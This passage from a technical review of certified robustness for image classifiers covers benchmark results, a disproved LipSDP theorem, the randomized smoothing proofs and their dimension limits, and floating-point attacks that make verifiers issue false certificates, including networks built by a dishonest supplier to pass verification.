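| Test | Earlier result | Leading result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | at least 65% certified (2018) | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% (IBP, retuned) | 83.54% / 66.04% |
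| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% (IBP, retuned) | 54.84% / 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% (IBP, retuned) | 41.89% / 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 76.3% / 62.6% (2021) | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 45.6% / 35.0% (2023) | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 | 18.8% / 14.2% (2023) | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The ℓ∞ figures for 2026 come from Melis and colleagues and from the networks in the verifier competition. The ℓ2 figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

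ℓ∞ certificates have improved at small radii, but only slightly at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialized network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also ranks Lipschitz-based methods first on this test. Among ordinary ReLU networks, the best result in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 35.84%, and plain IBP reaches 35.28% with careful tuning. All of these are far below the best adversarially trained network's 73.71% accuracy under attack, but much of that lead comes from the network's size and extra training images, since the small teacher network reached only 41.99%.

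Some of the apparent progress also came from tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four methods with the same automated search and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Old methods did much better than in their published results. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and at 8/255 each of the four methods achieved some of the best trade-offs.

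Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of choosing a method's settings by its score on the test set, though they followed it in their main experiments to keep their results comparable. When they used separate images to choose the settings, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. The certificates for the test images are valid either way, but when the settings are chosen on the test set, certified accuracy on that set overstates the share of new images the network will certify.

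Lipschitz networks have gained more from scale. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts of the image's features, and its training algorithm moves the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. This made it practical to train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet at radius 1, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% to 22.4%. The gain at radius 36/255 is less impressive than it looks in the table, because BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, had already reached 40.7% when trained with extra synthetic images.

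On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt model classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, about one point less than the best adversarially trained network, and has a proof of robustness for 81.7% within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. In most directions, these certificates cover a much shorter distance than the ℓ∞ ones. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the certified radius. But the ℓ2 certificates also cover a change of 36 brightness steps to a single number, while the ℓ∞ limit is 8. Neither guarantee implies the other, so the 81.7% and the 40.39% are not directly comparable.

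LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) is 41.2%, well below the 56.08% that Zargarbashi and colleagues measured for randomized smoothing. However, randomized smoothing needs many runs of the network for each certificate, while LipNeXt needs one.

### A theorem that was false

In at least one case the mathematics itself was wrong. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, which finds a tighter Lipschitz bound than the product of the layers' constants. According to their theorem, any L that satisfies a matrix inequality is a valid bound, and LipSDP looks for the smallest such L. The method has three versions, which trade accuracy for speed.

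Within a year, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the theorem for the most accurate version. Their counterexample is a network with one input and two hidden units,

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2. Its output drops from about 1.02 at x = 0 to about −0.03 at x = π/2, so its Lipschitz constant must be well above zero. Yet the matrix inequality holds for L as small as one likes. With L = 0.001, the theorem would imply that the output changes by less than 0.002 over that distance.

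The output of a single ReLU or tanh unit never falls when its input rises. The mistake was in a lemma that extended a condition of this kind to the difference between two units. Pauli and colleagues gave a counterexample with two ReLU units. When the inputs change from −1.5 and 0 to 0 and 1, the difference between the inputs rises from −1.5 to −1, but the difference between the outputs falls from 0 to −1.

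Dropping the terms that link different units fixes the theorem and leaves a diagonal matrix in the inequality. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) states the theorem in this form and notes the difference from the original. The error was dangerous because it made L too small. A certified radius is a margin divided by L, so anyone who used the faulty version could have certified radii that were much too large.

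The proof that exact verification is NP-complete also contained mistakes, though its conclusion was correct. Katz and colleagues had translated a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables into a question about a network, so that solving one would solve the other. But the network's inputs are real numbers, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that some solutions for the network do not correspond to any true-or-false solution of the puzzle. An earlier version of that work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), had already repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and shown that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with only one layer. No certificate depended on this result, because it concerns how long verification may take, not whether its answers are right.

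## Randomized smoothing

A deterministic verifier has to follow the attacker's change through every layer of a network, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying a different classifier. It takes any base classifier f, adds random noise to the input many times, and returns the class that f gives most often. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c,

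where the noise adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The certificate applies to g, while f itself may remain as fragile as before.

Smoothing works because two nearby images have almost the same cloud of noisy copies. An ImageNet input contains about 150,000 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the cloud hardly changes, so the share of copies that f puts in each class hardly changes either.

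In 2018 Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues turned this idea into a proof with inequalities from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation's output can depend on one part of its input. They trained the first classifier with certificates for ImageNet. Bai Li and colleagues then used information theory to prove a larger radius, but both groups' radii were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the largest radius that the class probabilities can support.

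### The theorem and its proof

Let pA be the probability that f gives the top class when it sees a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem also holds if pA is replaced by a lower bound and pB by an upper bound.

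The proof is shortest with only two classes, A and B. An attacker who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows only that f assigns A to a share pA of the original cloud. The proof therefore has to cover the worst classifier consistent with this, the one that assigns A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

To find it, compare how densely the two clouds cover each point z. The density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

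exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and grows with that distance. The worst classifier gives A to the points where this ratio is lowest, and those points fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same share of the old cloud must swap some of these points for points beyond the boundary. The ratio is higher there, so that region has a larger share of the new cloud. Statisticians know this step as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

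The worst classifier is therefore linear. Its boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, because that is where a flat boundary cuts off a share pA of the old cloud. The new cloud's center is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of A in the new cloud is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and Φ⁻¹(pB) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), so this radius is the same as in the theorem.

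With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, the share of A can fall from 99% to 91% at worst. It can reach 50% only if the attacker moves the image by at least 1.16.

The proof also shows that the radius R cannot be improved without knowing more about f than pA. The linear classifier in the proof has the same pA as f, and its smoothed version changes its prediction just beyond R. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing doesn't change its predictions, and the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

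### Estimating the probabilities

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their certification program first runs f on 100 noisy copies of the image and picks the most common class. It then runs f on 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that class appears. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on pA, which exceeds the true pA with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. The program doesn't need to estimate pB separately, because pB can't be larger than 1 − pA.

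If f classifies 99,000 of the 100,000 copies as "cat", the lower bound on pA is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.15, instead of the 1.16 that pA = 0.99 would give. Taking pB as 1 − pA reduces the radius more when f's predictions are spread over many classes. If pA is 0.7 and the runner-up's probability is 0.1, the theorem gives a radius of 0.45, but the program returns at most 0.26.

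Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the same answer, the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.81σ. Even a constant classifier, whose true radius is infinite, cannot be certified beyond this limit. The limit is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and about 4.35σ with a million. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop abruptly to zero at the limit.

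Predicting a class without certifying it takes far fewer samples. A second program runs f on, for example, 100 noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class if that class leads clearly enough. With probability at least 1 − α, the program returns g's prediction or abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 samples and on 1% when it used 10,000.

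An attacker can exploit the program's option to abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a change to the input slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the top class with barely more than half the votes. The smoothed classifier g still gives the same answer, but a finite sample can't establish it, so the program abstains. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong answer inside the ball but doesn't guarantee an answer.

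The theorem also assumes ideal Gaussian noise and exact arithmetic, which real computers only approximate.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, its designer can use a network of any size. The network does have to classify noisy images well, and ordinary networks don't, since they see almost no such images in training. Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer and colleagues before them, trained f on images with the same Gaussian noise added. These are their results with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier:

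| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.0 |

The noise level in the third row is probably a misprint. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.91, so the 19% must come from a higher noise level. The accuracy without attack was then lower than 57%. The figures come from a sample of 500 test images, so each has a standard error of up to about two percentage points.

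Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one value in the image by all 255 brightness steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each.

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. It also affects classes unequally. Suppose the input is a single number and f returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. With σ = 2, fewer than 39% of the noisy copies land in A's interval even when x is in the middle, so the smoothed classifier never returns A. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) discusses work by Mohapatra and colleagues, who found that enclosed regions like this one shrink as σ grows, which lowers accuracy for some classes more than for others.

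The biggest later improvement came from removing the noise before classifying. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treated the pair as f, so the theorem still applies. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues then used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, as ready-made denoisers. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for this method with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier. With σ = 0.5, the method classifies 74.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and certifies 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0. The 2019 figures at those two radii were 49% and 37%.

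At radius 1.0 the certified accuracy of 52.4% is more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt, the large deterministic network, achieved in 2026.

### The dimension barrier

Most work on adversarial training uses the ℓ∞ norm, but Gaussian smoothing certifies the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R is easy to convert to an ℓ∞ certificate, but the radius shrinks to R/√d, where d is the number of input values. This is because an attacker who may change each value by at most ε can make a change with ℓ2 length as large as ε√d.

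A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 then gives an ℓ∞ radius of 1/√d, or about 0.0026. This is less than one gray level (0.0039), so the ℓ∞ certificate covers no altered 8-bit image. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual limit, would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 samples agreed, that would require noise with σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

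In 2020, three groups showed that changing the shape of the noise would not improve the guarantee, as long as the proof uses only the class probabilities. An improvement had still seemed possible in 2019.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. They considered a base classifier that adds up all the values in the image and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise on d values partly cancels, so it moves the total by only about σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the total by εd. A change of a few times σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to flip the answer, for the same reason that tiny changes flipped the toy cat classifier. For symmetric noise with standard deviation σ, their bound on the certified ℓ∞ radius is

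r ≤ (σ / (2√2·√d)) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB ).

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this upper bound on the ℓ∞ radius is 2.3 gray levels for the 224 by 224 image. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76 gray levels, so no other noise of this kind could do more than about three times as well. Uniform noise does much worse, since its ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They proved that any noise that protects every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε must have variance that grows in proportion to ε²d for at least 99% of the pixels. Certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do.

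*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general version of this result, which allows a different noise distribution at every input. It assumes that a classifier with a clear majority at x must keep that majority at every input within ε of x, and that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some classifier must be able to tell their noisy copies apart. For the ℓ∞ norm, both conditions can hold only if ε is at most a constant divided by √d, where d is the input dimension. For ℓ2, the limit is a constant that does not grow with d.

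All three results concern what a proof can establish from class probabilities alone. They do not show that smoothed neural networks are vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks beyond the limit. The limit arises because hypothetical classifiers, such as one that sums every pixel, have the same class probabilities as the real network. A proof that used more facts about the network could rule those classifiers out.

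Dvijotham and colleagues got larger certified radii by computing many statistics of the base classifier's output instead of one probability, but Yang and colleagues estimated that this takes 100 times as much computation as the ordinary method. Mohapatra and colleagues used the gradient of the smoothed probabilities along with the probabilities themselves. Blum and colleagues suggested, as future work, compressing the image to fewer dimensions before adding noise. Yang and colleagues noted that their theorem covers two classes and might not hold for methods that use the probabilities of many classes jointly, though the methods in use compare only the top two.

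Other noise shapes did help against attacks measured by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Yang and colleagues showed that uniform noise works better there than Laplace noise, the earlier choice. On ImageNet at an ℓ1 radius of 4, certified accuracy rose from 14% to 25%, and to 39% with better training.

The barrier also matters less than the formulas imply when extra pixels add little information. Cohen and colleagues observed that a larger version of the same photograph stays recognizable under stronger noise. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ in proportion to √d. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same, which they took as confirmation that the radius is proportional to σ/√d. The result also shows that enlarging a picture need not shrink its ℓ∞ radius, because the larger picture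 tolerates more noise.

Converting an ℓ2 guarantee to an ℓ∞ guarantee works well for small images and small changes. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of test images at that limit in 2020, when the best deterministic method in their comparison certified 54.0%. The leading deterministic result in 2026 is only 66.04%. The conversion works much less well at 8/255, where the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. The diffusion-based classifier that Sun and colleagues tested with σ = 1.0 certified 7.32% of images at radius 1.75, while the best deterministic network certifies 40.39% at 8/255.

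### Noise that varies with the input

The best noise level σ varies from image to image. Sun and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a diffusion-based classifier with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.02% of images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 32.17% at radius 0.5 and 19.34% at radius 1.0. An image near the border between two classes needs light noise to be classified correctly, while an image far from any border could tolerate heavy noise and be certified at a large radius.

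In 2020 and 2021, three groups searched for the best noise level σ for each test image and put it into the formula of Cohen and colleagues. Súkeník and colleagues showed that the resulting certificates were unjustified. The proof behind the formula assumes that the system uses the same σ for the original image and the attacker's input, so it no longer applies if the system picks a different σ for the attacker's input.

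The earlier example with a single input number shows how the guarantee can fail when σ is chosen separately for each input. The base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. At x = 0 with σ = 0.5, A gets 95.4% of the votes, and the formula gives a certified radius of 0.84. Suppose the system chooses σ = 2 at x = 0.1. A then gets only 38% of the votes and the answer is B, even though 0.1 is well within the certified radius.

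A tiny change in the noise level is enough to cause this in high dimensions, whereas in one dimension the change has to be large. Noise with σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet input almost always has a length within about one unit of 194. Raising σ by 1% raises the typical length to about 196, so a classifier could distinguish the two noise levels by length alone and answer A for one and B for the other. Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much σ can fall between two inputs before no certificate based on class probabilities is possible, however close the inputs are. With pA = 0.99, the limit is 7.6% on MNIST, 3.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on ImageNet. *SmoothMix* (2021) contains a similar proof that the guarantee shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows.

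The theorem of Cohen and colleagues was correct, but it requires a constant σ, and the later methods applied it without meeting that condition. Their certificates could still happen to be true, but the theorem did not justify them, so nobody could rely on the published certified accuracies. One of the three groups, Alfarra and colleagues, pointed out the problem in a revised version of their paper.

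The first of two kinds of repair lets σ vary with the input, but slowly enough that a modified theorem still applies. Súkeník and colleagues built a scheme in which σ depends on the distance from the image to its nearest neighbors in the training set. It gave larger radii than fixed noise at low noise levels but generally did worse at high ones. Numerical problems kept it from running on ImageNet. In their overview, Anderson and colleagues found no notable improvement in certified accuracy.

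The second repair keeps σ constant throughout the certified ball and lets it change outside. Inside the ball, the system behaves the same as one with fixed noise, so the original theorem applies again. Wang and colleagues, and later Alfarra and colleagues, did this by storing a region of constant σ around each input as it arrived. The answer to one input could then depend on which inputs came before it.

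In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed the need for storage. They train a second smoothed classifier whose classes are noise levels (σ), such as 0.5 and 1.0. It picks a σ for each image and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The main classifier then uses that σ and certifies a radius for its own prediction, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate gets half of the permitted error probability, so the total stays at 0.001. The proofs have also been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

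Their ImageNet results, in percent, show how much varying the noise helps. Multiscale, an earlier method, tries several noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that certifies the image.

| Method | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
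| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The new method beats Multiscale at the three middle radii, but fixed noise with σ = 0.5 beats both there without any extra training of the classifier. Varying the noise is useful mainly to someone who wants a single system that works at small radii and can still certify some images at radius 2.0. Varying the noise can't overcome the dimension barrier, because Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers noise that differs from input to input.

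### The cost of sampling

Certification typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph, while a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. Hardware has since become faster, but models have become larger. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for standard smoothing with a diffusion denoiser and only 10,000 samples, and 23 seconds for their own method.

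Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, object to smoothing's error probability, α, as well as the computation it requires. They argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules smoothing out where security is critical, and that lowering it would take far more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. When all the samples agree, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes exactly twice as many samples for the same radius. With 100,000 samples, the same cut lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Their objection to the error probability is stronger when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, because each new set of random samples is another chance of a false certificate.

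In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed ProxC, a faster method that gives up the guarantee for each input. It replaces the slow certificate computation with a quick test, such as whether the classifier's top score on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabeled images to set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, the test has at most a 5% chance of approving an answer that an attack has flipped.

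One version of the method uses the same smoothing bound but applies it to the average error instead of to each image. With σ = 0.5 and an attacker limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, an error rate of 2.7% on unattacked noisy images can rise to at most 5% under attack. To guarantee the 5% limit, the designer therefore tunes the threshold for a 2.7% error rate on unattacked noisy images.

On ImageNet this reduced the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one. The system still takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to choose its answer, so the total fell from 2,000 runs to 51. With the one-run test, 56.11% of images passed, compared with 70.06% for ordinary smoothing. Using the full certificate for images that failed the one-run test raised the share that passed to 72.35%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

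The 5% is a share of all inputs, including those the test rejects. If the test approved attacked images as often as it approved images in the experiment, up to about 9% of the approved answers could be wrong because of an attack. The errors may also be concentrated in particular classes or images, because the guarantee does not hold for each one separately. The guarantee also assumes that the images, before tampering, come from the same source as the calibration sample. This is reasonable when an attacker tampers with other people's photographs. But an attacker who can choose the photograph may pick one that the test gets wrong every time, and a guarantee about the average does not protect against this.

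## Proofs about real numbers and code that runs in floating point

The theorems behind certificates are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers mostly work with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits and round off the rest. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 digits, and double precision keeps 53.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic with the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. It equals 1 in real arithmetic and in double precision. But 2²⁴ + 1, or 16,777,217, needs 25 binary digits, one more than single precision holds, so it is rounded to 16,777,216 and the subtraction gives 0. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

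Each layer of a neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and rounding makes its output depend slightly on the precision and the order of addition. A certificate can therefore be false even when its proof is correct. Rounding in the verifier can make a certified radius too large, and rounding in the network makes the program that classifies the images compute a slightly different function from the one in the theorem.

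The danger of rounding errors depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only submit inputs has to exploit the rounding errors the network already makes, which are usually tiny, but one who supplies the network can design it to make large ones.

### Attacks on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained two robust networks in the normal way and allowed the attacker to choose only the inputs. They first darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, rejecting a copy that was darker by one part in ten million. They then used MIPVerify to find the image in the ball around it where the correct class had the smallest lead, which was tiny. Random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel altered the rounding errors,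 sometimes enough to flip the network's answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five implementations of convolution, the networks' main operation, and refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The attack refuted certificates only for darkened images, not for any original test image.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found false certificates for unaltered test images. They moved each image toward the decision boundary in tiny steps until the network's classification changed, measured the distance, and ran the verifier at that radius. Verification should always fail there, because the radius includes an image that the network classifies differently. For an ordinary small MNIST network, a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images, or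 15.8%. For a toy network with a single hidden unit, β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images.

These rates overstate the problem because the researchers chose each radius to reach just as far as the counterexample. They also measured the distances in floating point, so some of the changes may have been slightly longer than the radius. For linear classifiers, they also ran a stricter test that used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance. Across 45 classifiers trained on MNIST, the highest success rate was 23.24% in the floating-point test and 0.16% in the stricter one.

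In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three networks with Lipschitz certificates. The certifier computed in exact fractions, so only rounding in the network could make its certificates false. A search with no limits on the input or radius found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Users care more about the radii at which they normally certify a system. At these standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked every certified test image and found no counterexample among 8-bit images. The attacks could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are far smaller than the margin by which most images pass the check.

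Lower precision makes the errors larger. When the same networks ran on 16-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates at radii up to about 0.009.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

A company or regulator might use a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's model, which gives a dishonest supplier a reason to build a network that passes.

Murray added 1,000,000 to the output of every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the certificates stay the same. But in single precision, neighboring numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding wipes out much of the small difference between the classes. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images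 at radius 0.3. Murray found 8-bit counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network, the same change produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

Incomplete verifiers have some protection against rounding because their bounds are loose. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images that Jia and Rinard used, but none of the darkened ones. To fool it, they had to build a network with two scores. One score is always 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a unit that outputs zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN merges several layers into one to save time, so its rounding errors differ from those of the network. It proved that the unit stays at zero, but rounding in the running network could push the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ and change the answer. The attack worked with all five implementations of convolution.

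In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input pattern switches on. The network exploits rounding in the optimization software that MIPVerify uses, so MIPVerify wrongly certifies it as robust. Szász and colleagues later found that the network also fools two other verifiers that use optimization, but none that rely on bound propagation alone.

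### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can give. They proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

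For example, in single precision, adding 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gives exactly 2 with no rounding, so a verifier that adds in this order computes the interval [2, 2]. A program that adds 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0, which lies outside the interval.

A verifier can avoid this by following the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. But the order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can change between runs on parallel hardware. Because the order can vary, the verifier would have to find the one that gives the lowest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

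They used sums like these to build backdoors that depend on the computer and not on the input. They took a robust MNIST network and added a few units whose output changes with the precision or the order of addition. When that output takes the wrong value, the network misclassifies almost everything. One network was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% accurate in single precision. Another, Order1, ran in PyTorch on a graphics card and was 0.11% accurate when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

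Szász and colleagues built three order-sensitive networks, each harder for verifiers than the last, and tried to verify all their networks on 100 test images. In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of the images.

| Verifier | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed | missed |
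| β-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed | caught |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ | missed | caught | caught | missed | caught |
| RefinePoly | missed | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed | software error |

Every verifier missed the precision-sensitive network and Order3. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order2 to luck, because those verifiers' methods are not guaranteed to cover every order of addition.

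Order3 behaved normally in all eight combinations of library, hardware and batch size that the researchers tried, so missing it may be harmless in practice. The precision-sensitive network and Order2 failed on real machines. These failures do not contradict any theorem, because the verifiers' proofs concern the network in exact arithmetic. The failures show that a dishonest supplier can make the deployed network behave completely differently from the certified one.

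### Noise that leaves a trace

Randomized smoothing avoids part of this problem. Its theorem holds for any base classifier, so rounding inside the network only means the theorem applies to a slightly different classifier. The weak point is the earlier step, where the program adds noise to the image.

Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploited that step with a base classifier that fits on one line. It takes a single number x and returns 1 if

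(x − a) + a = x, with a = 210/255,

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it always returns 1. In floating point, the result depends on the last digits of x. If x came from adding noise to a, it almost always passes the test. If x is noise added to 0, it passes only about 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, and a simpler version with a looser confidence bound certifies 1.26. But the smoothed classifier gives the other answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. Ilya Mironov had used a similar weakness against privacy software in 2012.

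The smoothing proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating point, the last digits can reveal which image a copy came from, and with thousands of pixels there may be hardly any overlap. Voráček and Hein used this to build a two-class classifier for CIFAR-10 images. On 1,000 test images it had 100% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could use such a classifier for images close to a known test set and an ordinary network for everything else. Voráček and Hein compare this to car makers using software that recognized emissions tests.

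The attack needs a maliciously built classifier. For ordinary networks, Voráček and Hein found almost no difference between the usual certificates and those from a procedure that accounts for rounding. At σ = 0.5, for example, both procedures certified 50.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.5.

Jin and colleagues reported an attack on randomized smoothing that changes only the input. It succeeded on up to 21.11% of MNIST images, although the stated chance of a false certificate was 0.1%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and doubt that it shows a rounding error. The attack apparently counted any majority for another class as a success, without testing whether the majority was statistically significant. It also tried many altered images in turn, so some were likely to succeed by chance.

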